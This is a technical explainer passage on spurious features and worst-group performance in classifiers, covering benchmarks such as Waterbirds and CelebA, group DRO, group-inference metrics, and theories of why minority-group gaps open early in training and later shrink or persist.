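# Finding unlabelled groups affected by spurious features from performance gaps during training

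## Groups, spurious features and performance gaps

An image classifier learns from labelled photographs how to label new ones. Training adjusts it until its answers match the labels, but does not specify which part of the picture the answers should depend on. For example, if most training photographs of ducks also show water, the classifier can score well by using the water to identify ducks, and then fail on a duck in a meadow. Some researchers call this kind of misleading association a spurious correlation. Others write about shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities using these different names mostly cite work from their own field.

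The failures occur on particular kinds of example, and a high average score hides them. During training, a classifier improves faster on some kinds of example than on others. Researchers can use these differences to find affected examples that nobody has marked, but the differences can also mislead them in several ways.

### Waterbirds

Much of the work on this problem uses an artificial dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The dataset labels seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as "waterbird" and all other species as "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear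 against the matching background.

Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The table gives the size of each group and, in the last column, a network's test accuracy on it after standard training. The accuracies come from a single run in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026).

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy, Kumar's run |
|---|---|---|---|
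| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 72.95% | 99.7% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.84% | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.17% | 57.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.04% | 93.6% |

A model that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. (Answering "landbird" every time would yield only 76.8%.) It would be wrong on the other 240. Average training accuracy alone cannot distinguish this model from one that recognises birds and makes scattered mistakes on one image in twenty. Average test accuracy can, because Sagawa and colleagues split the test birds of each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background model would be right on exactly half of the test images.

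### Features, groups and gaps

The *core feature* is the part of the input that determines the correct label, here the bird. A *spurious feature* is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it, here the background. Which feature is core depends on the task. If the task were to name the landscape, the forest would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one. For its theory, *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) writes each input as a sum, $x = v_c + v_s + \xi$, of a core feature vector, a spurious feature vector and a noise term. Real photographs can't be separated this neatly, but the formula shows that every example contains both features and that a model may use either or both.

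A *group* is the set of all examples with the same label $y$ and spurious feature value $a$, written $g = (y, a)$. Within each class, the spurious feature agrees with the label in the *majority group* and disagrees with it in the *minority group*. Because these terms compare groups within a class, waterbirds on water are a majority group even though there are less than a third as many of them as landbirds on land.

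*Standard training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model's output fits the label. Every example has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land supply 1.2% of the terms in the sum. Training takes many small steps over repeated passes through the data. One pass is an *epoch*, and a saved state of the model along the way is a *checkpoint*. A model has *converged* once further training hardly changes its loss.

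Let $\text{Acc}_g$ be the fraction of group $g$ that the model classifies correctly, and $n_g$ the number of training examples in that group. Then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g .$$

The weights $n_g/n$ correct for the evenly split test set. In Kumar's run, the network classified 85.8% of the test images correctly, but weighting the four accuracies in the table by the training shares gives 97.0%. A user would see the weighted accuracy if new data resembled the training data, yet it barely reflects the network's misclassification of more than four in ten waterbirds on land.

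A *performance gap* can mean several things, and papers do not always make clear which. It may be the difference between two groups of one class: in Kumar's run, 36.3 percentage points between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and 21.9 points between the two landbird groups. Or it may be the distance from the average to the worst group, 39.7 points in the same run. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, call this last quantity accuracy disparity and subtract the other way round, so that theirs comes out negative. Either kind of gap can also be a difference in loss,

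$$\Delta_{\text{loss}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{min}}}\sum_{i \in \text{min}} \ell_i - \frac{1}{n_{\text{maj}}}\sum_{i \in \text{maj}} \ell_i ,$$

where "min" and "maj" stand for the minority and majority group of a class. A loss gap is the finer measure, since two groups can both reach 100% accuracy while the model remains less confident on one of them.

It also matters which data the gap comes from. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds. After one epoch its worst-group accuracy was 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on the test images. At convergence the training figure had risen to 100%, so the gap on the training data had vanished, while on the test data the worst group stood at 60.0% against an average of 97.3%. Anyone who looked only at the training set at that point would have found no problem. (The distance between a group's training and test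 performance is a different quantity again, the *generalisation gap*.)

Results for the same method vary between papers. For standard training on Waterbirds, worst-group test accuracy is 57.3% in Kumar's run, 62.6% in Yang and colleagues' table, 63.7% in a second experiment by Sagawa and colleagues with a wider search over settings, and 72.6% in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021). This 15-point spread is larger than many of the improvements that papers report, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which run it came from.

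### Other benchmarks

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is gender. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) reports that 22,880 of the 162,770 training images show blond women and 1,387 show blond men. Liu and colleagues list women without blond hair as a second minority group, but they far outnumber the blond men, and "minority" here refers more to disagreement with the correlation between gender and hair colour than to rarity.

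In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so negation is the spurious feature. The smallest group, pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. In CivilComments, the model must decide whether an online comment is toxic, a label that correlates with the mention of certain demographic identities. Eight identities and two labels make 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

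Colored MNIST consists of coloured handwritten digits. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, ten digits form five classes, and 99.5% of the training images in each class have that class's colour. UrbanCars, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), has two spurious features. Each image shows a city or country car against a city or country background, beside a city or country object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only the background fails to match in 4.75%, only the object fails to match in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. Li and colleagues report a separate gap for each of the last three cases, since one cannot tell from the worst group alone which feature a model uses.

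A method's success on one of these datasets is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods' scores across datasets and found only a mild correlation between results on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a negative correlation between results on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark.

### What full annotation achieves

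A *group annotation* records which group an example belongs to. If every training example has one, a developer can replace the average in the objective by a maximum. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or *group DRO*, minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst off:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At each step it samples a group, increases that group's weight (by more if the loss is high), rescales all the weights to sum to one, and scales the model update by the sampled group's weight. In their tuned comparison, this raised worst-group test accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

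These gains depend on stopping training early or penalising large parameters so that the model doesn't fit the training data perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues ran both methods to convergence on CelebA without such measures, each ended at 41.1%.

Group DRO is better treated as a reference point than as an upper bound for methods without training annotations. Liu and colleagues treat it as an oracle that sets such a bound, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments a method that infers its own groups reached 90.3% on CelebA, slightly above the 88.9% they list for group DRO.

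The annotations also don't have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true annotations and 37.8% for standard training under the same penalty. This is encouraging for methods that infer groups, although lipstick is a much better proxy for gender than most of them will have.

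### Why the groups are usually unknown

The first obstacle is the amount of work annotation takes. Liu and colleagues point out that annotating CivilComments means marking every comment with every identity it mentions, as well as judging whether it is toxic. A small annotated validation set (examples held back from training for choosing settings) takes much less work, and many methods assume one is available. But annotators can't label even a hundred examples for a spurious feature until someone has identified it.

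The second obstacle is harder to remove with money. In ImageNet, a popular image dataset, many training photographs in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Li and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 used the watermark to recognise cartons. None of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark, and the network's accuracy on that class was 48%, compared with 76% overall. When Li and colleagues laid a similar watermark over every validation image, overall accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark is the name of a carton factory, which no annotator would have thought to include in a list of plausible confounders. Delzer and Bender cite similar cases, including a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag and a pneumonia detector that used hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays.

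Holding data back does not expose such a feature if the held-out data contain the same correlation, which they normally do after a random split. The training data alone are also not enough, in general, to identify which features are spurious. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains that two causal accounts can produce the same distribution of inputs and labels but differ in which feature will remain reliable elsewhere. Any procedure that finds spurious features without outside information therefore relies on an assumption about them, for instance that a network learns them sooner than the core feature.

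### Scoring a guess at the groups

*Group inference* assigns training examples to groups without annotations. Many methods do this by flagging a set $F$ of examples as probable minority members; Just Train Twice, for example, flags those that a briefly trained first model gets wrong. On a benchmark, where the true groups are known, three numbers describe how well $F$ captures a target group $G$:

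$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap G|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{enrichment} = \frac{|F \cap G|/|F|}{|G|/n}.$$

Precision is the share of flagged examples that belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group that the method flags. Enrichment is the group's share of the flagged examples divided by its share of the data. Flagging the whole dataset gives perfect recall but an enrichment of 1, the value expected from flagging at random.

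Kumar's method, which tests whether blurring an image changes the prediction, flagged 462 Waterbirds training images. These included 169 of the 240 images in the two minority groups, giving a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Minority images make up 5.0% of the training data, so they are about 7.3 times as common in the flagged set. Kumar argues that recall matters more than precision, because giving extra weight to a majority image by mistake does little harm, while a minority image that the method misses stays outnumbered. That is plausible if the flagged set is used only to rebalance training. It is harder to identify the spurious feature by looking at the flagged images, because nearly two thirds of them are not from the minority groups.

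Liu and colleagues report a recall of 87.5%, a precision of 19.1% and an enrichment of 15.92 on Waterbirds, but their target is only the waterbirds on land. Because that group has just 56 members, its maximum enrichment is about 86, compared with 20 for the two minority groups together. Their precision and enrichment therefore can't be compared with Kumar's.

All three measures and every performance gap defined above require knowing the true groups. Even when the groups are known, a gap can have different causes. A network may do badly on waterbirds on land because it uses the background, because 56 pictures are too few to learn from, or because those particular birds are hard to recognise. When does a gap show that a network relies on a spurious feature, and how can anyone detect this reliance when the groups are unknown?

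## Why a spurious feature opens a gap early in training

After one epoch on Waterbirds, the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified only 7.1% of its worst group's training images correctly, compared with about 50% for random guessing. So the network had already learned something that pushed this group towards the wrong answer. Class imbalance is part of the explanation, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, which makes "landbird" a good first guess for any picture. The background may be the other cause. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a ResNet-50 on the same dataset and, every few epochs, fed it training images of landbirds on land in three versions: the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than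 the output for the bird.

Researchers usually explain this order by *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient-based training to learn simple features before complex ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) compared an image classifier at successive points in training with shallower networks. At first, a shallow network could account for nearly everything the classifier had learned about the labels. Deeper networks were needed only later, and the classifier kept the simple function as it learned more complicated ones. This bias is often useful, and many researchers think it helps explain why very large networks generalise at all, but it does harm when the simple feature is spurious.

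The meaning of "simple" is less clear. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature uses several notions of simplicity that are not equivalent, such as a function varying slowly or having few linear pieces. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say a network shows simplicity bias if its output depends essentially on a low-dimensional projection of the input, and they observed this on Waterbirds. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity by the length of a description. Yang and colleagues call a feature simple if it varies little relative to its size. Their analysis is the most direct account of how a gap opens between groups, and it starts from a result about networks in general.

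### An almost linear start

*The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that, early in training, a two-layer network makes almost the same predictions as a linear model trained on the same data (strictly, a model that is linear in the input values and the length of the input). The network's first layer multiplies the $d$ input values by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and the second layer takes a weighted sum of the results.

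A gradient step on one image also changes the network's output on every other image, by an amount that depends on the neural tangent kernel. In a linear model, the change is proportional to the overlap (inner product) of the two inputs. Hu and colleagues showed that a network with random starting weights behaves nearly like a linear model early in training if its inputs are high-dimensional and well spread out. The resemblance lasts for a number of steps proportional to $d \log d / \eta$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the data vary enough in every direction, that is long enough for the linear model to reach its optimum.

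Yang and colleagues add groups to this result through the data model $x = v_c + v_s + \xi$. Each class has its own core feature vector $v_c$, and each spurious attribute, such as a particular background, has its own vector $v_s$. All these vectors are orthogonal to one another, and the noise $\xi$ is Gaussian. The labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and the loss is the squared difference between output and label. The starting weights come in pairs that cancel, so the output begins at exactly zero for every input.

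### Strength and correlation in the first phase

While all outputs are close to zero, the error on each example is roughly its entire label. Every step therefore adds about the same vector to the weights of the linear model, a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i .$$

The core feature of class $c$ occurs in all $n_c$ examples of that class, always with the same sign, so its contributions add up. A spurious feature $v_s$ occurs in $n_{c,s}$ examples of class $c$ and $n_{c',s}$ examples of the other class $c'$, with opposite signs, so those contributions partly cancel. The model's output on a feature is the inner product of that feature with the weights, which brings in the feature's length a second time. Theorem 4.1 of Yang and colleagues puts this together. After $t$ steps,

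$$f_t(v_c) \approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\; c\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad f_t(v_s) \approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\; c\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n},$$

where $\zeta$ is the average slope of the nonlinear function at the start. The factor in front is the same for both features and grows steadily with time. What distinguishes them is the squared strength $\|v\|^2$ and a count: the core feature has its class's share of the data, and the spurious feature has the difference between its frequencies in the two classes. The approximation holds with high probability for up to about $\sqrt{d^{1-\alpha}/\eta}$ steps, where $\alpha$ is a constant below one quarter, and its relative error vanishes as $d$ grows.

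An example's output is the sum of what its two features contribute, plus noise. In a majority example both contributions point towards the correct label. In a minority example the spurious feature is one that mostly accompanies the other class, so its contribution points the wrong way. Corollary 4.2 turns this into a statement about separability. If every majority group has at least $K$ examples and every minority group at most $k$, then within a class the average outputs of the two groups are at least

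$$\frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\cdot\frac{2\|v_s\|^2 (K-k)}{n}$$

apart, and when the noise is small compared with this distance, nearly all examples fall on their own group's side. The strength of the core feature does not appear in the expression, because majority and minority examples of a class share the same core feature. It only affects whether the minority's output ends up on the wrong side of zero.

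A third group of photographs may have a background that is common in neither class, such as a plain studio wall. The spurious feature then contributes close to zero to the model's output, which lies between the outputs for the other two groups. With more than two classes, as in Colored MNIST, several minority groups can separate from one another in the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples split equally between two classes, and 95% of each class belongs to the majority group. The spurious feature has squared strength 2, and the core feature has squared strength 1. For simplicity, we ignore the noise and the common factor in front.

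The core feature contributes $1 \times 500/1000 = 0.5$ towards the correct label in every example. The water background occurs in 475 waterbirds and 25 landbirds, so it contributes $2 \times (475-25)/1000 = 0.9$ towards "waterbird", and the land background contributes 0.9 towards "landbird". The total is $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$ for a majority example and $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$ for a minority example, so the network misclassifies every minority example even though it has also been learning the core feature.

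| Majority share of each class | Core contribution | Spurious contribution | Majority output | Minority output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With a 60% majority, the outputs are 0.7 and 0.3. This gap in output still produces a gap in loss, but no examples are misclassified. Searching for the minority among misclassified examples would therefore find nothing, although the outputs still form two groups. This is one reason Yang and colleagues designed their method, SPARE, to cluster outputs.

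Now suppose each feature has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The same formulas then give a spread of about 0.57 in the outputs within each group at a 95% majority, and 0.37 at a 60% majority. At 95%, the network gets 76% of the minority and under 1% of the majority wrong. At 60%, it gets 21% and 3% wrong. With noise, even a mild correlation can therefore produce a visible accuracy gap, but the two groups overlap heavily, and neither their errors nor their outputs separate them cleanly.

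The classes in Waterbirds are very unequal in size, which affects where each group starts out. Putting the real group sizes into Theorem 4.1, with a squared strength of 1 for both features, gives 1.49 for landbirds on land, 0.59 for landbirds on water, 0.41 for waterbirds on water and −0.49 for waterbirds on land. Only the last group is on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and it also has the lowest accuracy at the end of Kumar's run. The land background appears with 3,498 landbirds and only 56 waterbirds, so it outweighs the core feature of the much smaller waterbird class. (These figures leave out a constant shift towards the larger class, which would lower the values for waterbirds further.) Waterbirds on water, a majority group, also start out below landbirds on water, a minority group. Comparing outputs across classes would therefore be misleading, so group inference has to work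 within one class at a time.

### Noise in the second phase

The linear model reaches its optimum after a number of steps proportional to $d \log d/\eta$. By then its outputs are no longer near zero, and counting signs is not enough to predict the outcome, which now depends on each feature's *noise-to-signal ratio* $R = \sigma/\|v\|$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise along that feature.

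Suppose first that there are no minority examples. Bird and background then predict the label equally well, and the model can produce the correct output of 1 from any mixture of the two, with $a_c$ coming from the core feature and $a_s$ from the spurious one. The mixtures differ in how much noise they let through. Drawing an amount $a$ from a feature also amplifies the noise along it, which adds a term proportional to $a^2R^2$ to the loss. The cheapest mixture satisfies

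$$\frac{a_c}{a_s} = \frac{R_s^2}{R_c^2}.$$

If the background has a ratio of 0.1 and the bird a ratio of 0.5, the background contributes 25 times as much to the output as the bird. The background could plausibly have the lower ratio, because birds come in many shapes and poses while bamboo forests look much alike.

Theorem 4.3 of Yang and colleagues makes a weaker but rigorous claim. When the linear model has converged, the core feature's contribution to the output on majority examples satisfies

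$$|f_T(v_c)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_s}{R_c} + \text{terms that vanish as } n \text{ and } d \text{ grow}.$$

The ratios above give a bound of 0.28. If $R_s$ is much smaller than both $R_c$ and 1, the spurious feature almost entirely determines the output, even though the core feature is the better predictor over the whole dataset.

The theorem assumes classes of equal size and, more restrictively, minority groups whose share of the data shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. A fixed 5% minority violates the second assumption. Solving the same least-squares problem with that minority gives contributions of about 0.29 from the core feature and 0.62 from the spurious one. The minority output is then −0.33, which is still wrong, but the bird supplies almost a third of the majority output instead of 4%. The theorem describes an extreme case, in which the spurious feature dominates completely, whereas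 at the proportions of a typical benchmark the linear model uses both features.

Either phase can separate the groups. The first requires a spurious feature that is strong and highly correlated with the label, while the second requires one that is consistent from image to image. Once the spurious feature has brought the loss on majority examples close to zero, those examples provide little gradient for learning the bird. Yang and colleagues argue from this that the spurious feature's contribution persists for the rest of training, though this part of their account is informal.

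### When the minority's loss rises

Fazla and Hashemi arrive at the same threshold by another route and state it in terms of loss, which is easy to record during training. They consider an infinitely wide network and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the output multiplied by the label. Write $p$ for the majority's share of the data, and $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ for the strengths of the core and spurious features, which play the part of the squared strengths above. The network consists of two parts that share no weights, one receiving only the core feature and the other only the spurious one. Averaged over random starting weights, every margin begins at zero, where the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The margins then start to move at the rates

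$$\text{majority: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\beta^c + \beta^s(2p-1)\big), \qquad \text{minority: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\beta^c - \beta^s(2p-1)\big).$$

With strengths 1 and 2 and a 95% majority, these are 1.4 and −0.4, exactly as before. Their Theorem 1 follows directly. If

$$\beta^s(2p-1) > \beta^c,$$

then for some time after the start of training the minority's expected margin is negative and the corresponding loss is above $\log 2$, while the majority's loss is below it. In other words, training makes the network worse on the minority than it was before it had learned anything. In the worked example the threshold is a majority of 75%. A spurious feature in a dataset with 95% majorities needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature to cross it. One that is weaker than the core feature never does, however perfect the correlation, although the minority's loss will still fall more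 slowly than the majority's.

The two theories agree here only if the classes are the same size. Fazla and Hashemi treat the two backgrounds as opposite values of a single feature, so the threshold doesn't depend on class size and is the same for both minority groups. In Theorem 4.1, each background is a separate feature, and the two minority groups fare very differently on Waterbirds.

A second version of the model lets feature strengths vary between examples. A minority example's loss then rises at first only if its spurious feature is strong enough relative to its core feature, and how strong is enough depends on how the two features add up over the dataset. Predictions for an image of a clear pelican in front of a blurred forest might therefore improve from the first step while those for the rest of its group get worse. The analysis also allows several spurious features, each adding a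 term. Two that are equally strong and equally correlated with the label, as the background and the object might be in UrbanCars, would cancel in an image where only one of them matches the label. Only the core feature would then affect that image's loss at first, so its early errors would not reveal the mismatch.

To test the condition, Fazla and Hashemi trained a linear model on synthetic data while varying the strengths and the majority share, and recorded the highest loss among minority examples. They report that the model's behaviour changes at the boundary given by the condition. But the test supports the general pattern better than the exact boundary, because the strengths in that dataset multiply the inputs directly. By Fazla and Hashemi's own derivation, the minority's loss should then begin to rise where $(\beta^s)^2(2p-1)$ exceeds $(\beta^c)^2$. If the spurious feature is twice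 as strong as the core feature, that is at a majority of 62.5%, not 75%.

### Learning without the linear approximation

Both theories replace the network with something close to a linear model, and a real network might behave differently. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids this step by analysing a two-layer network. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, trains both layers on the logistic loss. Each input is a list of $d$ values that are either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two values differ and $-1$ if they are equal, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. Neither value alone is informative, so no linear model can learn the rule. The third value is spurious and equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples. All the values have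 the same size, so "simple" here describes the form of the rule, not the strength of the feature.

The network still learns the spurious feature first, and much more abruptly. In Yang and colleagues' first phase, the feature's contribution grows in proportion to time, but here the weights on the spurious value grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to $\tfrac{1}{2}-\lambda$. This is half the difference between the majority's and the minority's share of the data, and the same factor appears in the other two theories. The weights that encode the XOR rule also grow exponentially, but from a push about $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller. At the end of this phase, the network classifies almost every typical input by its spurious value.

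The spurious feature's growth then slows, because the majority examples already have large margins and generate little gradient. The XOR feature does not catch up, because these margins also suppress its growth exponentially. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that by the time the network would have learned XOR without the spurious feature, its accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority as $d$ grows. Like Theorem 4.3, but unlike the analysis of the first phase, this result needs a minority whose share vanishes, here faster than $1/\log d$. For larger minorities, they have simulations in which the network eventually learns the XOR rule as well.

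They also conclude that a developer who stops training an identification model before the first phase ends may collect errors that have little to do with the minority group.

### Where the theory stops

These results are about features that are strong, consistent or simple in form, whether or not they are spurious. A spurious feature that is none of these opens no early gap. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, for example, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits. The pixel's position identified the digit, so the pixel and the shape both always predicted the label. A network trained with SGD relied on the shape first, and did so for a long time. When they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage over Muon, a newer optimiser, at recognising digits without the pixel.

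The optimiser also affects when a network learns a spurious feature. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one after another, in order of strength. Muon rescales each update so that all its directions have about the same size, and a simplified version of it learns all features at the same speed. On the digit images, the network trained with Muon began to rely on the pixel earlier than the one trained with SGD. An early signal that identifies the minority under SGD may therefore be weaker or appear at a different time under another optimiser.

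Real image datasets also fall outside the theorems' conditions. Hu and colleagues' result, and with it Yang and colleagues', requires more training examples than input values. Colored MNIST satisfies this, with 50,000 training images of 2,352 values each. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, while Fazla and Hashemi put the input dimension of the datasets they use at around 50,000. The usual experiments on Waterbirds also start from a network already trained on ImageNet and not from random weights. Theorems 4.1 and 4.3 need a further assumption, that the linear approximation still holds when the network receives a feature in isolation, such as a colour without a digit, which never happens during training. Yang and colleagues checked this on Colored MNIST and found the two models close. (Corollary 4.2 does not need it.)

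For larger networks, the evidence is experimental, but it supports the same conclusion. When Yang and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on Colored MNIST, colour almost entirely determined its output on the majority group up to the second epoch. On Waterbirds, showing the network only the background hardly changed its output, while showing it only the bird changed it a lot.

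The theorems also cover only a short stretch of training. Theorem 1 of Fazla and Hashemi guarantees that the minority loss rises for some time, but doesn't specify how long. Yang and colleagues' theorems end when the linear model has converged and the network starts to use its nonlinear units. The feature a network ends up using may depend on factors that don't affect the early phase, such as the amount of training data. Theorem 4.1 depends only on the groups' proportions, so doubling the size of every group doesn't change its result. Marty and colleagues, who model learning as data compression, predict that more training data shifts networks from simple spurious features to complex ones, once the better predictions make up for the longer description. Networks trained on their partly synthetic benchmark followed this pattern.

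A sign of the later reversal appears in the first moments of training. Fazla and Hashemi also estimate how quickly the initial rates change. In the worked example with a 95% majority, the minority's margin starts to fall at a rate of 0.4, but its acceleration is positive, at about 0.35, so the fall slows from the start. This is mainly because the majority examples produce smaller gradients as their loss falls, and so add less and less to the weight on the spurious feature.

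## How gaps shrink, persist or reverse as training continues

In Fazla and Hashemi's model, the gap between the majority's and the minority's margins widens at a decreasing rate from the first step, however strong the spurious feature is. This result holds only for the start of training and doesn't establish whether the gap ever closes.

### A model with an exact solution

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari et al., 2024) studies a setup simple enough to follow throughout training. The inputs are points in $d$ dimensions that form two clusters, centred on $\boldsymbol{v}/\sqrt{d}$ and $-\boldsymbol{v}/\sqrt{d}$. Each cluster is normally distributed around its centre, with the same variance $\Delta$ in every direction. A fixed linear rule, the *teacher*, labels each point $y = \text{sign}(\bar{\boldsymbol{w}}\cdot\boldsymbol{x}/\sqrt{d})$. The model being trained, the *student*, is also linear,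 with output $\boldsymbol{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{x}/\sqrt{d}$. SGD adjusts its weights $\boldsymbol{w}$ to reduce the squared difference between output and label. Each step uses a new example, and $d$ examples make up one unit of time.

To create a spurious correlation, Jain and colleagues give both clusters the same size, variance and teacher, and let the teacher's direction overlap slightly with the shift $\boldsymbol{v}$. Most points in one cluster then have the label $+1$ and most in the other have $-1$, so each cluster contains one majority group and one minority group. The cluster corresponds to the background in Waterbirds, and the teacher's direction corresponds to the bird.

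When $d$ is large, three numbers are enough to describe the student. Jain and colleagues call them order parameters:

$$R = \frac{\boldsymbol{w}\cdot\bar{\boldsymbol{w}}}{d}, \qquad M = \frac{\boldsymbol{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{v}}{d}, \qquad Q = \frac{\|\boldsymbol{w}\|^2}{d}.$$

$R$ is the student's overlap with the true rule, $M$ its overlap with the spurious direction, and $Q$ its squared length. The expected loss on the cluster centred on $\boldsymbol{v}/\sqrt{d}$ is

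$$\epsilon = 1 - 2\alpha M - 2\beta R + M^2 + \Delta Q,$$

where $\alpha$ is the average label in the cluster and $\beta$ measures how informative the teacher's direction is within it. (For the other cluster, $M$ changes sign.) The randomness of SGD averages out in high dimensions, and the order parameters follow differential equations with exact solutions. $M$ and $R$ approach their final values exponentially, with time constants

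$$\tau_M = \frac{1}{\eta(v+\Delta)}, \qquad \tau_R = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta},$$

where $v = \|\boldsymbol{v}\|^2/d$ is the squared size of the shift and $\eta$ sets the step size. The reason for the difference is that gradient descent on a squared loss moves fastest along directions in which the inputs are large. Along the shift, the squared input averages $v + \Delta$, and along any direction at right angles to it only $\Delta$.

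In the paper's example, $v = 16$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, and the cluster alone predicts the label of 90% of the points. The student learns the spurious direction in about $1/(0.5 \times 16.1) \approx 0.12$ time units and the true rule in about $1/(0.5 \times 0.1) = 20$, which is 161 times as long. In 1,000 dimensions, these times correspond to roughly 124 and 20,000 examples. A smaller step size lengthens both times by the same factor.

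The table follows the student through this example, using values calculated from the equations. A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide.

| Time | Cosine with spurious direction | Cosine with true rule | Accuracy on the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.93 | under 1% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.97 | about 14% |

Jain and colleagues describe the effect of the spurious correlation as transient, and the first two columns of cosines are consistent with this. But the cosine drops only because the rest of the weight vector grows. The overlap with the spurious direction, $M$, rises to 0.80 within the first time unit and does not fall afterwards.

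The last column shows that at time 100 the student still misclassifies 86% of the minority, even though its direction almost exactly matches the teacher's. The squared loss causes this. Because 90% of the labels in a cluster agree, the best linear fit has an average output of about 0.8 there, and only minority points with an unusually strong core signal get an output on the other side of zero. The teacher is a linear rule that would classify every point correctly, but it doesn't minimise this loss.

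How much the gap shrinks depends on whether it is measured in loss or accuracy. From time 1 to time 100, the minority's average loss falls from about 3.1 to 1.4 while the majority's rises from 0.04 to 0.11, so the loss gap shrinks by more than half. The accuracy gap shrinks only from 100 percentage points to 86.

### When two losses cross

A gap can also change sign. Jain and colleagues let the two clusters differ in size and variance, and gave them slightly different teachers, whose cosine similarity is 0.9. They first removed the shift, so both clusters have the same centre and there is no spurious feature. In one example, the large cluster holds 80% of the data and has a variance of 0.1, while the small cluster holds 20% and has a variance of 1.

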